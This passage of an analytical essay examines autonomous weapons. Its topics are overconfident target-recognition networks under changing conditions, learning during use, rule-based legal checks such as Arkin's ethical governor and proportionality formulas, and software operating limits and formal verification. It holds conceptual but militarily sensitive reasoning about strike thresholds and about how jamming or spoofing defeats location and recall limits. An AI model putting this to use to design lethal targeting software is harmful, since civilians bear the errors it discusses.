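The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of detections. The error is zero in testing. In the new place the gaps are 30 and 20 points, so the weighted average is (200 × 30 + 100 × 20) / 300, or about 27 points. If the weapon strikes everything that scores above 0.9, it makes 10 false matches in testing and 70 in the new place, with the same code and scores.

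Engineers can correct overconfidence by rescaling the scores to fit examples kept out of training. This works for conditions like those in the examples. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports that Ovadia and colleagues found several popular ways of estimating a network's uncertainty became much less well calibrated when the data changed.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem at sea. The data were 71 recordings made over three days by a radar on the Chinese coast, as the sea went from fairly calm to rough. The objects to detect were a passing cargo ship, two steel buoys and a simulated target added to the data. The researchers trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and tested each one on the other 70. They then estimated the error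 rate in each recording from the detector's average confidence and compared it with the true rate. The estimates were off by an average of 32 percentage points when the detectors only had to tell a target from the sea, and 38 when there were five classes, with equal weight given to recordings with low and high error rates. The estimates were worst where the detectors made the most mistakes, because the detectors often stayed confident when they were wrong.

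Calibration can also fail when only the mix of objects changes. Suppose a tank score of 0.95 is well calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of tanks and lorries, so the odds that the object is a tank are 19 to 1. In a town with 39 lorries for every tank, the odds fall to 19 to 39, a probability of about 33%, even if every tank and lorry looks exactly as it did in testing. The network can correct for this only if someone supplies the expected ratio of lorries to tanks.

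A weapon can at least hold its fire when there is reason to distrust the score. Devitt argues that designers should make systems act differently when they are uncertain, and gives the example of a drone that normally checks a target using its camera, a human operator and other intelligence. If it loses communications and has only the camera, it may have to withdraw. Shaya proposes comparing the radar's viewing angle with those of the images in the library and passing the case to an analyst if the gap is large. An autonomous weapon has no analyst, but it could refrain from striking in such a case.

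Zang and colleagues offer a more general check, which compares the overall pattern of a detector's outputs with the mix of classes in its training data. Their best version estimated the error rate to within about 2 to 6 percentage points on average. However, the estimate covers a whole batch of signals and does not identify which ones the detector got wrong. Because the check uses the training mix as its reference, a real change in traffic could presumably look like a fault in the detector, or hide one.

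### Weapons that keep learning

The network could in principle keep learning during an attack and adapt to changing conditions. Moyes proposes banning any target profile that can change, or that the system can create, while the weapon is in use. He argues that a commander judges beforehand whether an attack is lawful, and must know what will trigger a strike to do so. If the profile changes after activation, the weapon is using a profile the commander has not approved. Germany's foreign minister had called for a ban on advanced weapons that set their own goals, and Moyes's rule would also cover those. Moyes would still let armed forces change profiles between uses, provided that they approve the new profile for that weapon and the commander understands it.

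States carry out legal reviews of new weapons. One could reply that if the reviewers knew the profile would change and approved that capability, the weapon is still the one they approved. Moyes answers that this would defeat the purpose of a review, because what the weapon counts as a target is central to what reviewers are supposed to assess.

His answer is strong against open-ended learning but weaker if engineers confine the learning within tested limits. Suppose the weapon has a fixed profile and a second one that keeps learning, and strikes only objects that match both. Whatever the second profile learns, the weapon can never strike an object that doesn't match the fixed one. Reviewers could test the fixed profile and know that this limit would hold.

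Even with this limit, a larger share of the matches can be civilian. On the invented supply road described earlier, the fixed profile matched 18 military vehicles and 9 civilian ones. If the second profile wrongly learns to reject 12 of the military vehicles and none of the civilian ones, 6 military and 9 civilian vehicles still match. A weapon with one shot, equally likely to meet any of these vehicles first, would then have a 60% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, up from 33%. Reviewers would therefore also need to limit how many true targets the second profile can reject, and it is hard to see how the weapon could check that during an attack, when nobody is labelling the vehicles it detects.

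The lack of labels is a general problem for learning during use. Zang and colleagues note that correct labels for radar signals are rarely available in time, and that a detector that learns from its own wrong answers can accumulate errors. A weapon that mistook a lorry for a tank and then trained on that label would become more likely to repeat the mistake. Even with correct labels, learning may not carry over to new objects. In *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026), further training helped a network recognise ships by sound if its training data included recordings of them from the new set of underwater microphones. It did no better than chance on seven ships that were not in the training data, even when the researchers increased the number of training ships about tenfold.

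So most of the benefit probably comes from examples that people have labelled, and engineers can add those between uses, as Moyes would allow. A ban on learning during use would then hamper armed forces less than it seems to, but it would still need to define learning carefully. For example, a radar might use a fixed formula to raise its detection threshold as the waves get rougher. The signal needed to trigger a strike would change during use, but a commander could know in advance how the formula works.

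### Simple backgrounds and the open sea

Hughes, a legal scholar at Lancaster University, concludes that fully autonomous weapons should not use deep learning (learning with many-layered neural networks) to recognise targets unless it can account for context and people can explain how it works. Hughes accepts that such weapons could comply with the law in some very narrow circumstances but considers the risk of striking unlawful targets too great. One example of those circumstances might be use on the open sea, where there are no buildings or trees and often few civilians.

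Ships are easier to find offshore than near the shore. *O2Former* (2025) compares 11 methods of outlining ships in satellite radar images from two public collections. Every method had an average precision between 94% and 99% offshore, but near the shore it ranged from 37% to 92%, depending on the method and the collection. Much of the difference may come from crowding. *Pretraining Linear-Time Foundation Models on Information-Thin SAR Images* (2026) reports nearly the same result for single-ship images offshore (79.6%) and near the shore (79.5%). For images with five or more ships near the shore, the result was 65.7%, about 8 points lower than for similar images offshore.

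These tests all used a single class, "ship". A weapon also has to tell a warship from a ferry, and the empty water around a ship does not help it do that. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, trained networks to sort ships into cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats using images from one satellite system, then tested them on images from another. One network classified 64.5% of the ships correctly, recognising 99.8% of the cargo ships and none of the tankers or fishing boats. Calling every ship a cargo ship would have scored just as well, because 64.5% of the ships in the test were cargo ships.

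Confidence scores also did not reliably flag unfamiliar types of ship. In one test the researchers left tankers out of the training data, and even the best network's confidence scores were worse than chance at picking them out as unfamiliar. A changing sea background can also cause errors, and Zang and colleagues' detectors made such mistakes with high confidence.

The sea therefore helps most when nearly everything the sensor can detect is a lawful target. That may be true of missiles flying towards a warship, or of an area that civilian ships have left. Moyes also thinks a ship's missile defence could follow a rule to stop firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, provided the crew do not watch less closely as a result. In cases like these, "never" seems too strong for learned profiles. But a hand-written profile may also work well enough in these cases, so the military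 gain from learning could be small. The gain would be greatest in rough seas, where learned detectors can pick out signals that older methods miss, but Zang and colleagues found that confidence scores could not be trusted in changing seas.

Hughes's two conditions also do not quite separate dangerous profiles from safe ones. Anyone can explain a landmine's profile, and it takes no account of context, yet landmines kill many civilians. A well-tested network in an empty stretch of sea might do much less harm even if nobody could explain it. Explanation still has a use that testing cannot replace. An engineer who knows that a mine goes off under a load of 150 kg can predict that a tractor will set it off without testing one. With a network, someone has to think of the tractor and test it, and there are fewer such surprises to think of at sea than on a country road.

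## Writing the laws of war as program rules

Even if a network recognised every tank correctly, a strike on one could still be unlawful, because the crew might be surrendering or a bus might be passing. Some researchers have therefore tried to write the law into software that checks each proposed strike before the weapon fires.

### The ethical governor

The best-known early design is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology in the late 2000s. They named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine from running too fast. Other software finds targets and proposes attacks, and the governor allows or blocks each attack.

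1. The robot's other software proposes an attack and passes on what it knows about the target and its surroundings.
2. The governor checks the proposal against stored constraints, which programmers have taken from the laws of war and from the orders on when forces may shoot. Some constraints are prohibitions, such as a ban on firing at protected sites. Others are obligations, such as an order to attack enemy vehicles in a certain zone. The governor blocks the attack if it breaks any prohibition, or if no obligation calls for it.
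3. If the attack passes, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and their property from different weapons and aiming points. It looks for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with acceptable harm, and it accepts more harm for a more important target.
4. If it finds such a combination, it permits the attack. Otherwise it withholds permission.

Arkin's group ran the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack. Because the simulation had already labeled the people as fighters, the scenario tested the logic of the constraints but not whether a drone could tell fighters from mourners.

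The design consists entirely of rules written by people. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) point out in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* that the design has no way to connect those rules to methods that learn from data, which a weapon would probably need to recognise anything on a battlefield.

### From treaty articles to formulas

Zurek and his co-authors propose a hybrid design in which learned software may recognise objects and predict an attack's effects, while explicit rules carry out the legal tests. They want the tests to be explicit because armed forces must be able to justify an attack afterwards.

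The program first lists possible "decisions", each a combination of target, weapon, ammunition and method of delivery. It removes those aimed at unlawful targets, then predicts the possible results of the rest and their probabilities. It scores each result for military advantage and for civilian welfare, then averages the scores, weighted by probability. If bombing a bridge has an 80% chance of killing no civilians and a 20% chance of killing four, the expected harm is 0.8 deaths. The program ignores results below a minimum probability, so somebody has to set that minimum carefully. With a minimum of 1%, it would ignore a 0.5% chance of igniting a fuel store and killing 400 people, although that adds two expected deaths.

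The program puts the remaining decisions through five tests. Three come from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I: the proportionality rule, the duty to minimise civilian harm, and the duty to choose the target that endangers civilians least when several would bring a similar advantage. The other two rule out weapons that treaties forbid and attacks that fall short of the commander's goals. If no decision passes, the weapon does not attack. If several pass, the program ranks them by military advantage.

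Even the simplest of these rules is easy to get wrong. In 2022, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers wrote the rule on choosing between targets in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* as follows: if X and Y bring a similar advantage and X causes less harm, select X; otherwise select Y. Suppose X is worth 50 points of advantage and would kill one civilian, while Y is worth 10 points and would kill six. The advantages are not similar, so the formula selects Y, which is worse on both counts. The 2023 version corrects this by rejecting a target only if another has the same advantage and causes less harm. But the advantages must be exactly equal, so the rule would not apply to targets worth 50 and 49.9 points. The treaty uses the word "similar", so a programmer has to decide how close the two values must be.

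The 2023 proportionality formula also seems to be reversed as printed, so that for the same harm to civilians, a more valuable target can turn a lawful attack into an unlawful one. These errors are easy to correct, and anyone who can read the formulas can find them, which is an advantage over a rule stored in a neural network's weights. In a fielded weapon, though, each error would have affected every strike until someone noticed it.

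Both papers describe designs for a hypothetical system. Kwik and colleagues call their aim exploratory and take no position on whether anyone could build the system. Zurek and colleagues refer to a separate paper for experimental checks of some of the tests. *Model of a military autonomous device* assumes that the function for removing unlawful targets works.

The more recent *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is a benchmark that compares the military decisions of large language models with targeting norms from the same treaty. Nobody has programmed these models with legal rules. Testing them this way is presumably easier than controlling a weapon, because the designer of a simulated war can decide which buildings are hospitals.

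### Why "civilian" is hard to encode

Roughly, the treaty defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces, and a civilian object as anything that is not a military objective. Engineers can train a network on pictures to recognise T-72 tanks, but civilians have no common appearance for it to learn.

In case of doubt, the law presumes civilian status, which is easy to program as a default. The program treats everything as civilian and holds fire until it has enough evidence otherwise, so it does not need to recognise civilians. The difficult part is deciding what evidence is enough to override the default.

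Evidence that someone is a lawful target can also go out of date, because a civilian may be attacked only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Suppose a weapon's sensors detect a farmer firing a mortar. The software marks him as a lawful target, and he walks behind a barn. A programmer has to decide how long the mark should last. If it lasts a minute, it may expire while he is fetching more shells, but if it lasts a day, the weapon may kill him after he has stopped fighting. The treaty sets no time limit, and the right one depends on what he is doing behind the barn.

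Objects change status too, and may look the same afterwards. Sari cites an example from the British military manual, in which an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the unit has moved elsewhere.

*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) gives three reasons why following laws is harder than it seems: the rules are of different kinds, their words vary in meaning, and applying them takes "global reasoning". The farmer illustrates the last two. The meaning of "taking part" depends on the situation, and almost any fact might bear on it, such as whether a ceasefire began ten minutes ago. Programmers therefore cannot list all the facts that might matter.

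The law does not demand perfect classification, so these difficulties are not necessarily fatal. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the rule of distinction. The history of the duty to verify targets supports a less demanding reading. According to Sari, an early draft would have required attackers to ensure that their targets were military, but the states negotiating the treaty rejected that as unrealistic and settled on requiring them to do everything feasible. A commander who takes every feasible step and still makes a mistake has not broken this duty, so software that sometimes makes mistakes is not automatically unlawful. It must still be accurate enough, and a program needs that threshold expressed as a number.

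### Which number to enter

Governments disagree on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful, and most have not specified a number. The table applies the standards that Sari collects to an invented case in which a vehicle has a 60% chance of being a lawful target.

| Standard | Where it comes from | May the weapon strike at 60%? |
|---|---|---|
| Even slight doubt calls for more information | ICRC commentary on the treaty | No |
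| "Reasonable certainty" | France and Spain | Probably not |
| Only "substantial doubt" protects the target | United Kingdom | Depends on whether a 40% doubt is substantial |
| More likely than not | Norway | Yes |
| Honest good-faith belief, beyond "mere speculation" | United States | Depends on what the attacker believes |

Only the Norwegian standard converts directly into a number, a probability above 50%. The ICRC's would be close to 100%, and critics reject it because intelligence in war is rarely complete. The American standard depends on a person's good faith, which a program doesn't have. A programmer would have to ask what probability an honest officer would need before believing the vehicle was military, and honest officers may give different answers.

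Encoding Norway's standard as a threshold of 0.51 may also change how it works in practice. A careful officer can treat "more likely than not" as a minimum and require much more certainty before striking, but the software will strike every time a target scores 0.52. If 100 vehicles all scored 0.52, about 48 of the strikes would be mistakes, even if the scores were perfectly calibrated.

Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and on the harm a wrong identification would cause. This variable threshold could also be written as a formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack gains 50 points of military advantage if the target is lawful, and that the programmer accepts one expected civilian death for every 10 points of expected advantage. If *q* is the probability that the target is lawful and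 *H* is the number of civilians who die if it is not, the weapon may strike when the expected civilian deaths, (1 − *q*)*H*, are no more than 5*q*, so *q* must be at least *H*/(*H* + 5).

For a vehicle that may be a bus with 20 passengers, *q* must be at least 80%, which seems sensible. For a car with only a driver, the formula requires just 17%, so the weapon could strike a car that was probably civilian because only one person would die. That cannot be right, because the law allows some incidental harm from an attack on a lawful target, but here the civilian would be the target. A sliding threshold therefore needs a minimum, which brings back the disagreement between Norway and the others.

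### Proportionality as a formula

The rate of one death for every 10 points came from nowhere, and the proportionality rule needs a rate of the same kind. Kwik and colleagues write the rule as

*IH* / *MA* ≤ *p*,

where *IH* is the expected incidental harm to civilians, *MA* is the expected military advantage and *p* is the highest ratio that is not excessive. An attack at or below *p* is lawful and one above it is unlawful. The table applies the formula to three invented attacks.

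| Target | Advantage (points) | Expected civilian deaths | Ratio | *p* = 0.08 | *p* = 0.12 | *p* = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition store | 40 | 4 | 0.10 | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Radar station | 60 | 9 | 0.15 | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Command post | 90 | 18 | 0.20 | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |

If *p* were 0.25, all three attacks would be lawful. The law forbids "excessive" harm but does not give a value for *p*, so whoever enters that value decides which of these attacks may go ahead.

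Agreeing on *p* would not be enough, because the points are just as open to dispute. If another officer thinks the command post is worth 180 points, its ratio falls to 0.10 and the attack becomes lawful at *p* = 0.12. Zurek and colleagues also see scoring harm and advantage as the main difficulty, and comparing the scores as the easy part. The formula also treats one death for 10 points and 100 deaths for 1,000 points as equally acceptable. That may be right, but it is a moral assumption the programmer makes by choosing to divide deaths by points.

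The duty to minimise harm involves a similar choice. Kwik and colleagues have the program select the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, which may not be the attack with the least harm. Suppose a large bomb would bring 100 points of advantage and kill 10 civilians, while a small missile would bring 60 points and kill seven. The bomb has the lower ratio (0.10 against about 0.12), so the program selects it and three more civilians die. They justify this by arguing that the law does not make commanders give up too much advantage to spare civilians. Whether 40 points is too much to give up depends on what the commander needed the attack to achieve.

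But commanders have no formula either. All of them would rather cause five civilian deaths than 10, but reasonable commanders could disagree about bombing a hotel where the enemy's leaders are meeting. Zurek and colleagues doubt that any commander could state the exact weight they gave to each additional waiter injured. The legal test is whether a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances could have reached the same judgement. If that test allows a range of answers, a program whose *p* lies within the range might give lawful answers too. It would also treat two identical attacks in the same way, which a tired or frightened officer may not. A government that had to enter *p* would have to decide how many civilian deaths it would accept, and others could then dispute the figure.

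This reply seems right about *p* but weaker about the scores. A commander can give weight to something nobody foresaw, such as the hotel also sheltering families from a flood, but a program can do so only if its scoring covers it. Zurek and colleagues suggest that people could label many examples with scores and that a learning algorithm could extend those scores to new cases. But if half of the labellers would accept four deaths for a certain target and the other half would accept none, an algorithm that averages their answers would accept two, which none of them chose. Consistency is also a risk as well as a benefit, because if *p* is too high, every weapon running the program makes the same error, whereas a reckless officer affects only their own attacks.

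Programmers can avoid some of the weighing. Kwik and colleagues note that the proportionality test is unnecessary where an attack can cause no incidental harm, such as in an area with only military objects. Sari describes programming the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which in effect sets *p* to zero. This requires less advanced technology but severely limits where the weapon is useful. The rule is also harder to apply to property than to people, since in a town nearly every wall near a target is a civilian object.

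### "Attack x unless y is near"

To break off an attack when civilians are nearby, a weapon needs a second kind of profile, which describes things that should stop an attack. In the Article 36 paper on target profiles, Richard Moyes gives the general form of such profiles as "target profile is x, unless the proximity of y or z". His main example is a weapon that deactivates itself if it detects an ambulance.

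A rule to hold fire when the software recognises a red cross could save lives. If an ambulance stops to pick up the wounded beside a tank that the weapon is about to strike, the software could stop the attack even when nobody is watching. But the profile of an ambulance, like that of a tank, is only an approximation. Many kinds of vehicle carry the wounded in war, and mud or darkness may hide their markings. An enemy who learned of the rule could also paint red crosses on lorries to stop the weapon from firing, which might make armies less willing to respect the emblem.

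Moyes's deeper objection is that the rule shifts the burden of proof to civilians. A list of protected things could in practice reverse the presumption of civilian status, because a family in an unmarked van would have to display something on the list to be treated as protected.

Whether that happens depends on *x*. If the weapon strikes only when it has good evidence that an object is military, adding "unless an ambulance is near" can only remove strikes, and the family in the van is no worse off. The burden shifts if designers loosen *x* because they trust the exceptions to catch mistakes, or if commanders start using the weapon in places they would otherwise have avoided. Moyes is particularly worried about wider use. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a weapon without the rule would hit one ambulance in every 10 missions, and that the rule prevents 80% of those strikes. Over 100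 missions, the rule cuts ambulance strikes from 10 to two. But if the army feels safe enough to fly 600 missions, the weapon hits 12. The rule lowers the total only if the army flies fewer than 500 missions.

Moyes suggests that commanders should not count on such exceptions when they estimate how many civilians an attack will harm. They would have to be willing to launch the attack without the exceptions, and any harm the exceptions prevented would be a bonus. This would remove much of the temptation to use the weapon more widely. It would also remove much of the military reason to develop the exceptions, so armies might not develop them.

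A rule that stops a ship's gun when an aircraft crosses its line of fire is easier to program than the ambulance rule, which involves a legal category and the vague word "near". Aircraft show up clearly on radar against an open sky, and they can enter the line of fire in only a few ways. The software can calculate the crossing from position and speed. Because the gun can stop for any aircraft, the software does not have to work out whether one is civilian, and the pilot does not have to prove it. The main drawback is that an incoming missile may get through during the pause.

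### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, would object to an autonomous weapon even if programmers solved all these problems and it followed the law better than soldiers do. Like Brehm, they value a soldier's freedom to hold back, but they base it on the structure of the law, which permits attacks on lawful targets and never requires them. A weapon that strikes every lawful target it finds will kill people whom a soldier might have spared, because it turns this permission into something like an order.

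They illustrate this with a story that the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous, from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He had the right to shoot, but the man no longer looked like a "Fascist" to him, and he held his fire.

Shany and Shereshevsky see some merit in reading the story as an argument for compassion, but they rest their case on choice because of the usual reply that soldiers also feel anger and cruelty, which lead them to kill people they should not. In their view, an autonomous weapon fixes the outcome in advance. While a person controls the weapon, the outcome remains open, and both the attacker and the target can believe that the attack might not happen.

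Part of this objection applies only to one way of programming the weapon. In the design by Zurek and colleagues, the legal tests only rule out unlawful attacks. The final step ranks the remaining attacks by military advantage, which pushes the weapon towards using all the force the law allows. A designer could change that step, for instance by telling the weapon to spare a lone soldier who is carrying nothing. Arkin's governor already withholds fire from a lawful target unless someone's orders call for the attack. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that programmed restraint would weaken their argument, although they see few signs that states plan to develop it. They add that such mercy would still follow a rule written in advance. A programmer who wrote a rule for soldiers without weapons would probably not have anticipated a detail like the soldier's trousers.

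It is less clear why an open outcome should matter in itself. If a weapon spared one lawful target in 10 at random, nobody could predict whom it would kill, and every target could hope to be spared. Yet it is hard to believe that this lottery would restore anyone's dignity. Shany and Shereshevsky can answer that a person has to make the choice. But they also value choices that soldiers make on a whim, and a whim does not seem much better than a lottery. Orwell's choice is surely valuable because he saw a fellow human being and acted on it. This is the argument from compassion again, and the reply about anger and cruelty applies here too.

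Following the argument could also lead to more civilian deaths. The soldiers whom a human attacker might spare are lawful targets, while the people more accurate weapons would protect are largely civilians. Suppose human troops would spare two enemy soldiers in a battle and kill five civilians by mistake, and an autonomous weapon would spare neither soldier and kill one civilian. Using human troops would save the two soldiers, but four more civilians would die. Shany and Shereshevsky allow that a weapon that dramatically outperformed people might be justified despite their argument, but they do not say how large the improvement would have to be.

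People also disagree about where human choice matters most. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, argues that people should decide whenever humanity and military necessity conflict, but that they are not needed for automatic, instinctive actions such as fighting at close quarters. Yet close quarters are where a soldier is most likely to see the enemy's face, or a detail like the trousers that the man Orwell chose not to shoot was holding up. A soldier acting on instinct may have no time to choose, and then a machine takes away little, but Orwell evidently had time to decide not to shoot.

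The objection is strongest against weapons that target people on foot. It is weaker against weapons that target tanks, since a soldier who fires at a tank from two kilometres away rarely sees anything that would make him hold back, though he might if he saw the crew climbing out. It barely applies to a gun like the Phalanx, because the incoming missiles it shoots at have nobody aboard.

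## Software limits on area, time, number of strikes and shutdown

Operating limits are bounds on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, together with the means to stop the weapon. An order to stay in one valley, stop after an hour and fire no more than four times is much easier to write as code than the rule of proportionality, because people agree on how long an hour is but disagree about how much civilian harm is "excessive".

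*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, reports that all existing autonomous weapons let people restrict where, when and for how long they operate and what they may attack. Draft texts in the UN group list similar limits. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) points out that the limit on area was new, since the earlier text mentioned only time.

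### Area and time

To keep strikes inside a valley, the software needs a stored boundary and an estimate of the weapon's position. It must also estimate the target's position, because a drone can be inside the boundary while the tank it has detected is outside. If the target is outside, the software withholds the strike.

An enemy can interfere with the software's estimate of the weapon's position. Jamming drowns out satellite navigation signals, which the software can at least detect. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, and the software may then calculate that the weapon is over a permitted valley when it is over the next village. Without satellite signals, the software can work out the weapon's position from its measured movements, but the error grows over time.

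A careful programmer would shrink the permitted area on every side by the largest likely error. If the area is a rectangle of 5 by 2 kilometres and the position could be wrong by 500 metres, the weapon may strike only inside an inner rectangle of 4 by 1 kilometres, which is 4 of the original 10 square kilometres. If the position could be wrong by a full kilometre, no permitted area is left and the weapon should not strike.

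Programmers can also exclude places within the boundary. Boulanin and colleagues mention schools, hospitals and areas where civilians are likely to be. The exclusion works only if someone has mapped these places, and a school that moved into a warehouse last month may not be on the map. An army can also limit the area without a stored boundary by fixing the weapon in place or steering it by remote control.

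Software needs only a clock to enforce a time limit. Article 36 points out that the period that matters is when sensor readings can trigger force, which may be shorter than the flight. A drone could fly for 40 minutes, search for targets for ten of them, and return with its weapon locked. But if the software restarts after a power fault and counts from zero again, a one-hour limit can become almost two hours.

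A limit on duration, such as "for one hour", differs from a limit on clock time, such as "until six in the morning". If a launch slips by three hours, a weapon with only a duration limit will still search for an hour, but in morning traffic instead of on empty roads. A commander who chose the time because the roads would be empty needs both limits.

### Target types and number of strikes

A limit on target types is part of the target profile. The commander might permit tanks and exclude lorries, but the weapon will still strike a lorry that its software mistakes for a tank. Because bad weather makes such mistakes more likely, the software could check the quality of its sensor readings and hold fire when they are worse than those in testing.

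Boulanin and colleagues think this limit works best for objects that are military by nature and will remain so while the weapon is active, which is true of warships but not of bridges.

A limit on the number of strikes needs a counter and a definition of a strike. If a weapon misses a tank and fires again, it has used one strike under a rule that counts targets and two under a rule that counts shots. Loading fewer munitions sets a physical limit that holds even if the software fails.

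A limit on the number of strikes is harder to enforce across a group of weapons. Ten drones that share a limit of four strikes have to exchange messages to keep a common count. If they lose contact and each applies the limit separately, they could make 40 strikes. An army could instead give four of the drones one strike each before launch, but those four might not be the ones that find the targets.

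The number of strikes is also a poor guide to the harm each one can do. Article 36 contrasts a warhead that spreads blast and fragments over a wide area with a single projectile. One strike with a large bomb could kill more bystanders than four with small missiles, so a commander has to limit the size of each strike as well as the number.

### Losing contact, recall and self-deactivation

The software detects a loss of contact by measuring the time since the operator's last genuine message. After a set interval, the weapon might return, circle without striking, destroy itself or carry on. Enemy jamming, a hill in the way or a broken radio could all cause the silence, and the software may be unable to identify the cause.

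If a weapon stops whenever it loses contact, an enemy can stop it by jamming, so armies have a reason to let it continue without contact. Boulanin and colleagues advise users to plan for jamming and to rely more on other limits where jamming is likely. Under the US directive, a weapon that cannot keep to its limits must break off or ask the operator, and without a link it can only break off. But minimising failures under the directive means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets", so somebody has to decide what is acceptable.

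Recall is a command to stop or return. The software has to receive the command, check that it came from the operator and carry it out. Boulanin and colleagues put the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response at milliseconds to minutes. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 3.6 kilometres in two minutes, and by then it may also have released a missile that nobody can recall.

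The ability to recall a weapon is useful only if someone notices a reason to use it. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, under which supervising robots safely takes one person per vehicle, one per payload and one additional safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would therefore need 21 people, which would remove much of the reduction in staff that makes autonomous weapons attractive.

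A permission that expires can partly make up for a lost communications link. Suppose a weapon stops unless its operator renews permission to strike every ten minutes. If the enemy jams the link, the weapon stops within ten minutes. A weapon that stops only when it receives a recall command would be impossible to stop while jammed. The drawback of expiring permission is that the army loses the use of the weapon whenever the enemy jams it.

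Self-deactivation can work without any command. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on mines and booby-traps, defines it as a munition becoming inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted. The treaty requires anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to have a self-destruct mechanism, with self-deactivation as a backup. No more than 10% of the mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. These limits reduce the danger to people who return after a war, but do little to protect anyone who enters the minefield in its first week.

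An enemy has difficulty reaching a weapon's clock, strike counter and battery because they are inside it. Satellite positioning, lost-contact rules and recall depend on outside signals, so an army that expects jamming might rely instead on a short active period, which also limits the area the weapon can reach. A drone that flies at up to 60 kilometres per hour and locks its weapon ten minutes after launch can travel at most 10 kilometres, plus any wind drift, before the weapon locks, even if its software cannot determine its position.

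### How limits help a commander foresee the result

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge future strikes against objects that nobody has identified. The scope of that judgement depends partly on when the attack legally begins. Boulanin and colleagues argue that it begins at activation, because from then on the weapon endangers everything in its area that matches the target profile. On their view, the commander's judgement has to cover everything the weapon might strike until it stops. On another reading, the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target.

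Operating limits make that judgement manageable. The commander has to predict only what could match the profile in one valley during one hour, not which tank the weapon will find. Article 36 notes that a commander is likely to have less detailed information about a wider area.

An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose a profile produces 0.02 false matches per square kilometre per hour, and the weapon strikes every one. The expected number of false strikes, *m*, is

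*m* = 0.02 × area × hours.

If false matches happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−*m*), where *e* is about 2.718. The last column of the table assumes that the weapon is limited to one strike and that there are no lawful targets in the area.

| Area and time | Expected false strikes | Chance of at least one | Expected false strikes with a limit of one |
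|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² for half an hour | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.095 |
| 100 km² for half an hour | 1 | 63% | 0.63 |
| 100 km² for five hours | 10 | Over 99.9% | Almost 1 |

A mission that covers ten times the area for ten times as long has 100 times as many expected false strikes. Limiting each mission to one strike makes almost no difference to the expected number in the smallest mission, but it prevents about nine of the ten expected in the largest.

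However, the limit does not make the one strike it allows more likely to be correct. If the area also contains lawful targets, and correct matches are twice as common as false ones, a third of the strikes will be false with or without the limit. In the largest mission, the limit cuts the expected number of false strikes from 10 to about 0.33, but also cuts the expected number of correct ones from 20 to about 0.67.

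The limit is also much less useful if an army sends many weapons. With no lawful targets around, 100 weapons that each search 10 square kilometres for half an hour would make about 9.5 false strikes, even if each could strike only once. To prevent this, the army would need a limit on the whole operation, or someone to examine the results before sending more weapons.

The assumption that false matches are independent is often wrong, because civilian vehicles may travel in convoys. If false matches always came in groups of five, the smallest mission would still have 0.1 expected false strikes, but only about a 2% chance of any false strike. When a group did appear, the weapon could strike all five vehicles, and a limit of one strike would prevent four of those strikes. The rate of false matches may also vary. Fog can raise it over the whole area, and if all the civilian vehicles are parked,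 a longer search may add few new matches once the weapon has scanned them all.

### Proving that a weapon stays within its limits

Testers could run a weapon a thousand times without encountering the rare combination of events that makes it fire a fifth time when the limit is four. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule in every situation that a model of the program covers.

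The proof that a program cannot exceed a limit of four strikes is short. The strike counter starts at zero, the program fires only when the counter is below four, and each strike adds one to the counter. The counter, and therefore the number of strikes, cannot exceed four.

The proof fails if a restart sets the counter back to zero, because the weapon could then fire four more times. It also fails if two parts of the program read a count of three at the same moment and both fire. Engineers can use tools that search every state a model of the program can reach and list the steps that lead to a violation. They can then correct the program before anyone uses the weapon.

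Engineers can prove that a weapon never fires at a target whose estimated position is outside the permitted area. To extend the proof to the target's real position, they have to assume a maximum error in the estimate, and spoofing can make that assumption false. It is harder to prove that the weapon obeys a rule such as "never strike a bus", because the proof would need a mathematical definition of a bus in terms of sensor readings, and nobody has one.

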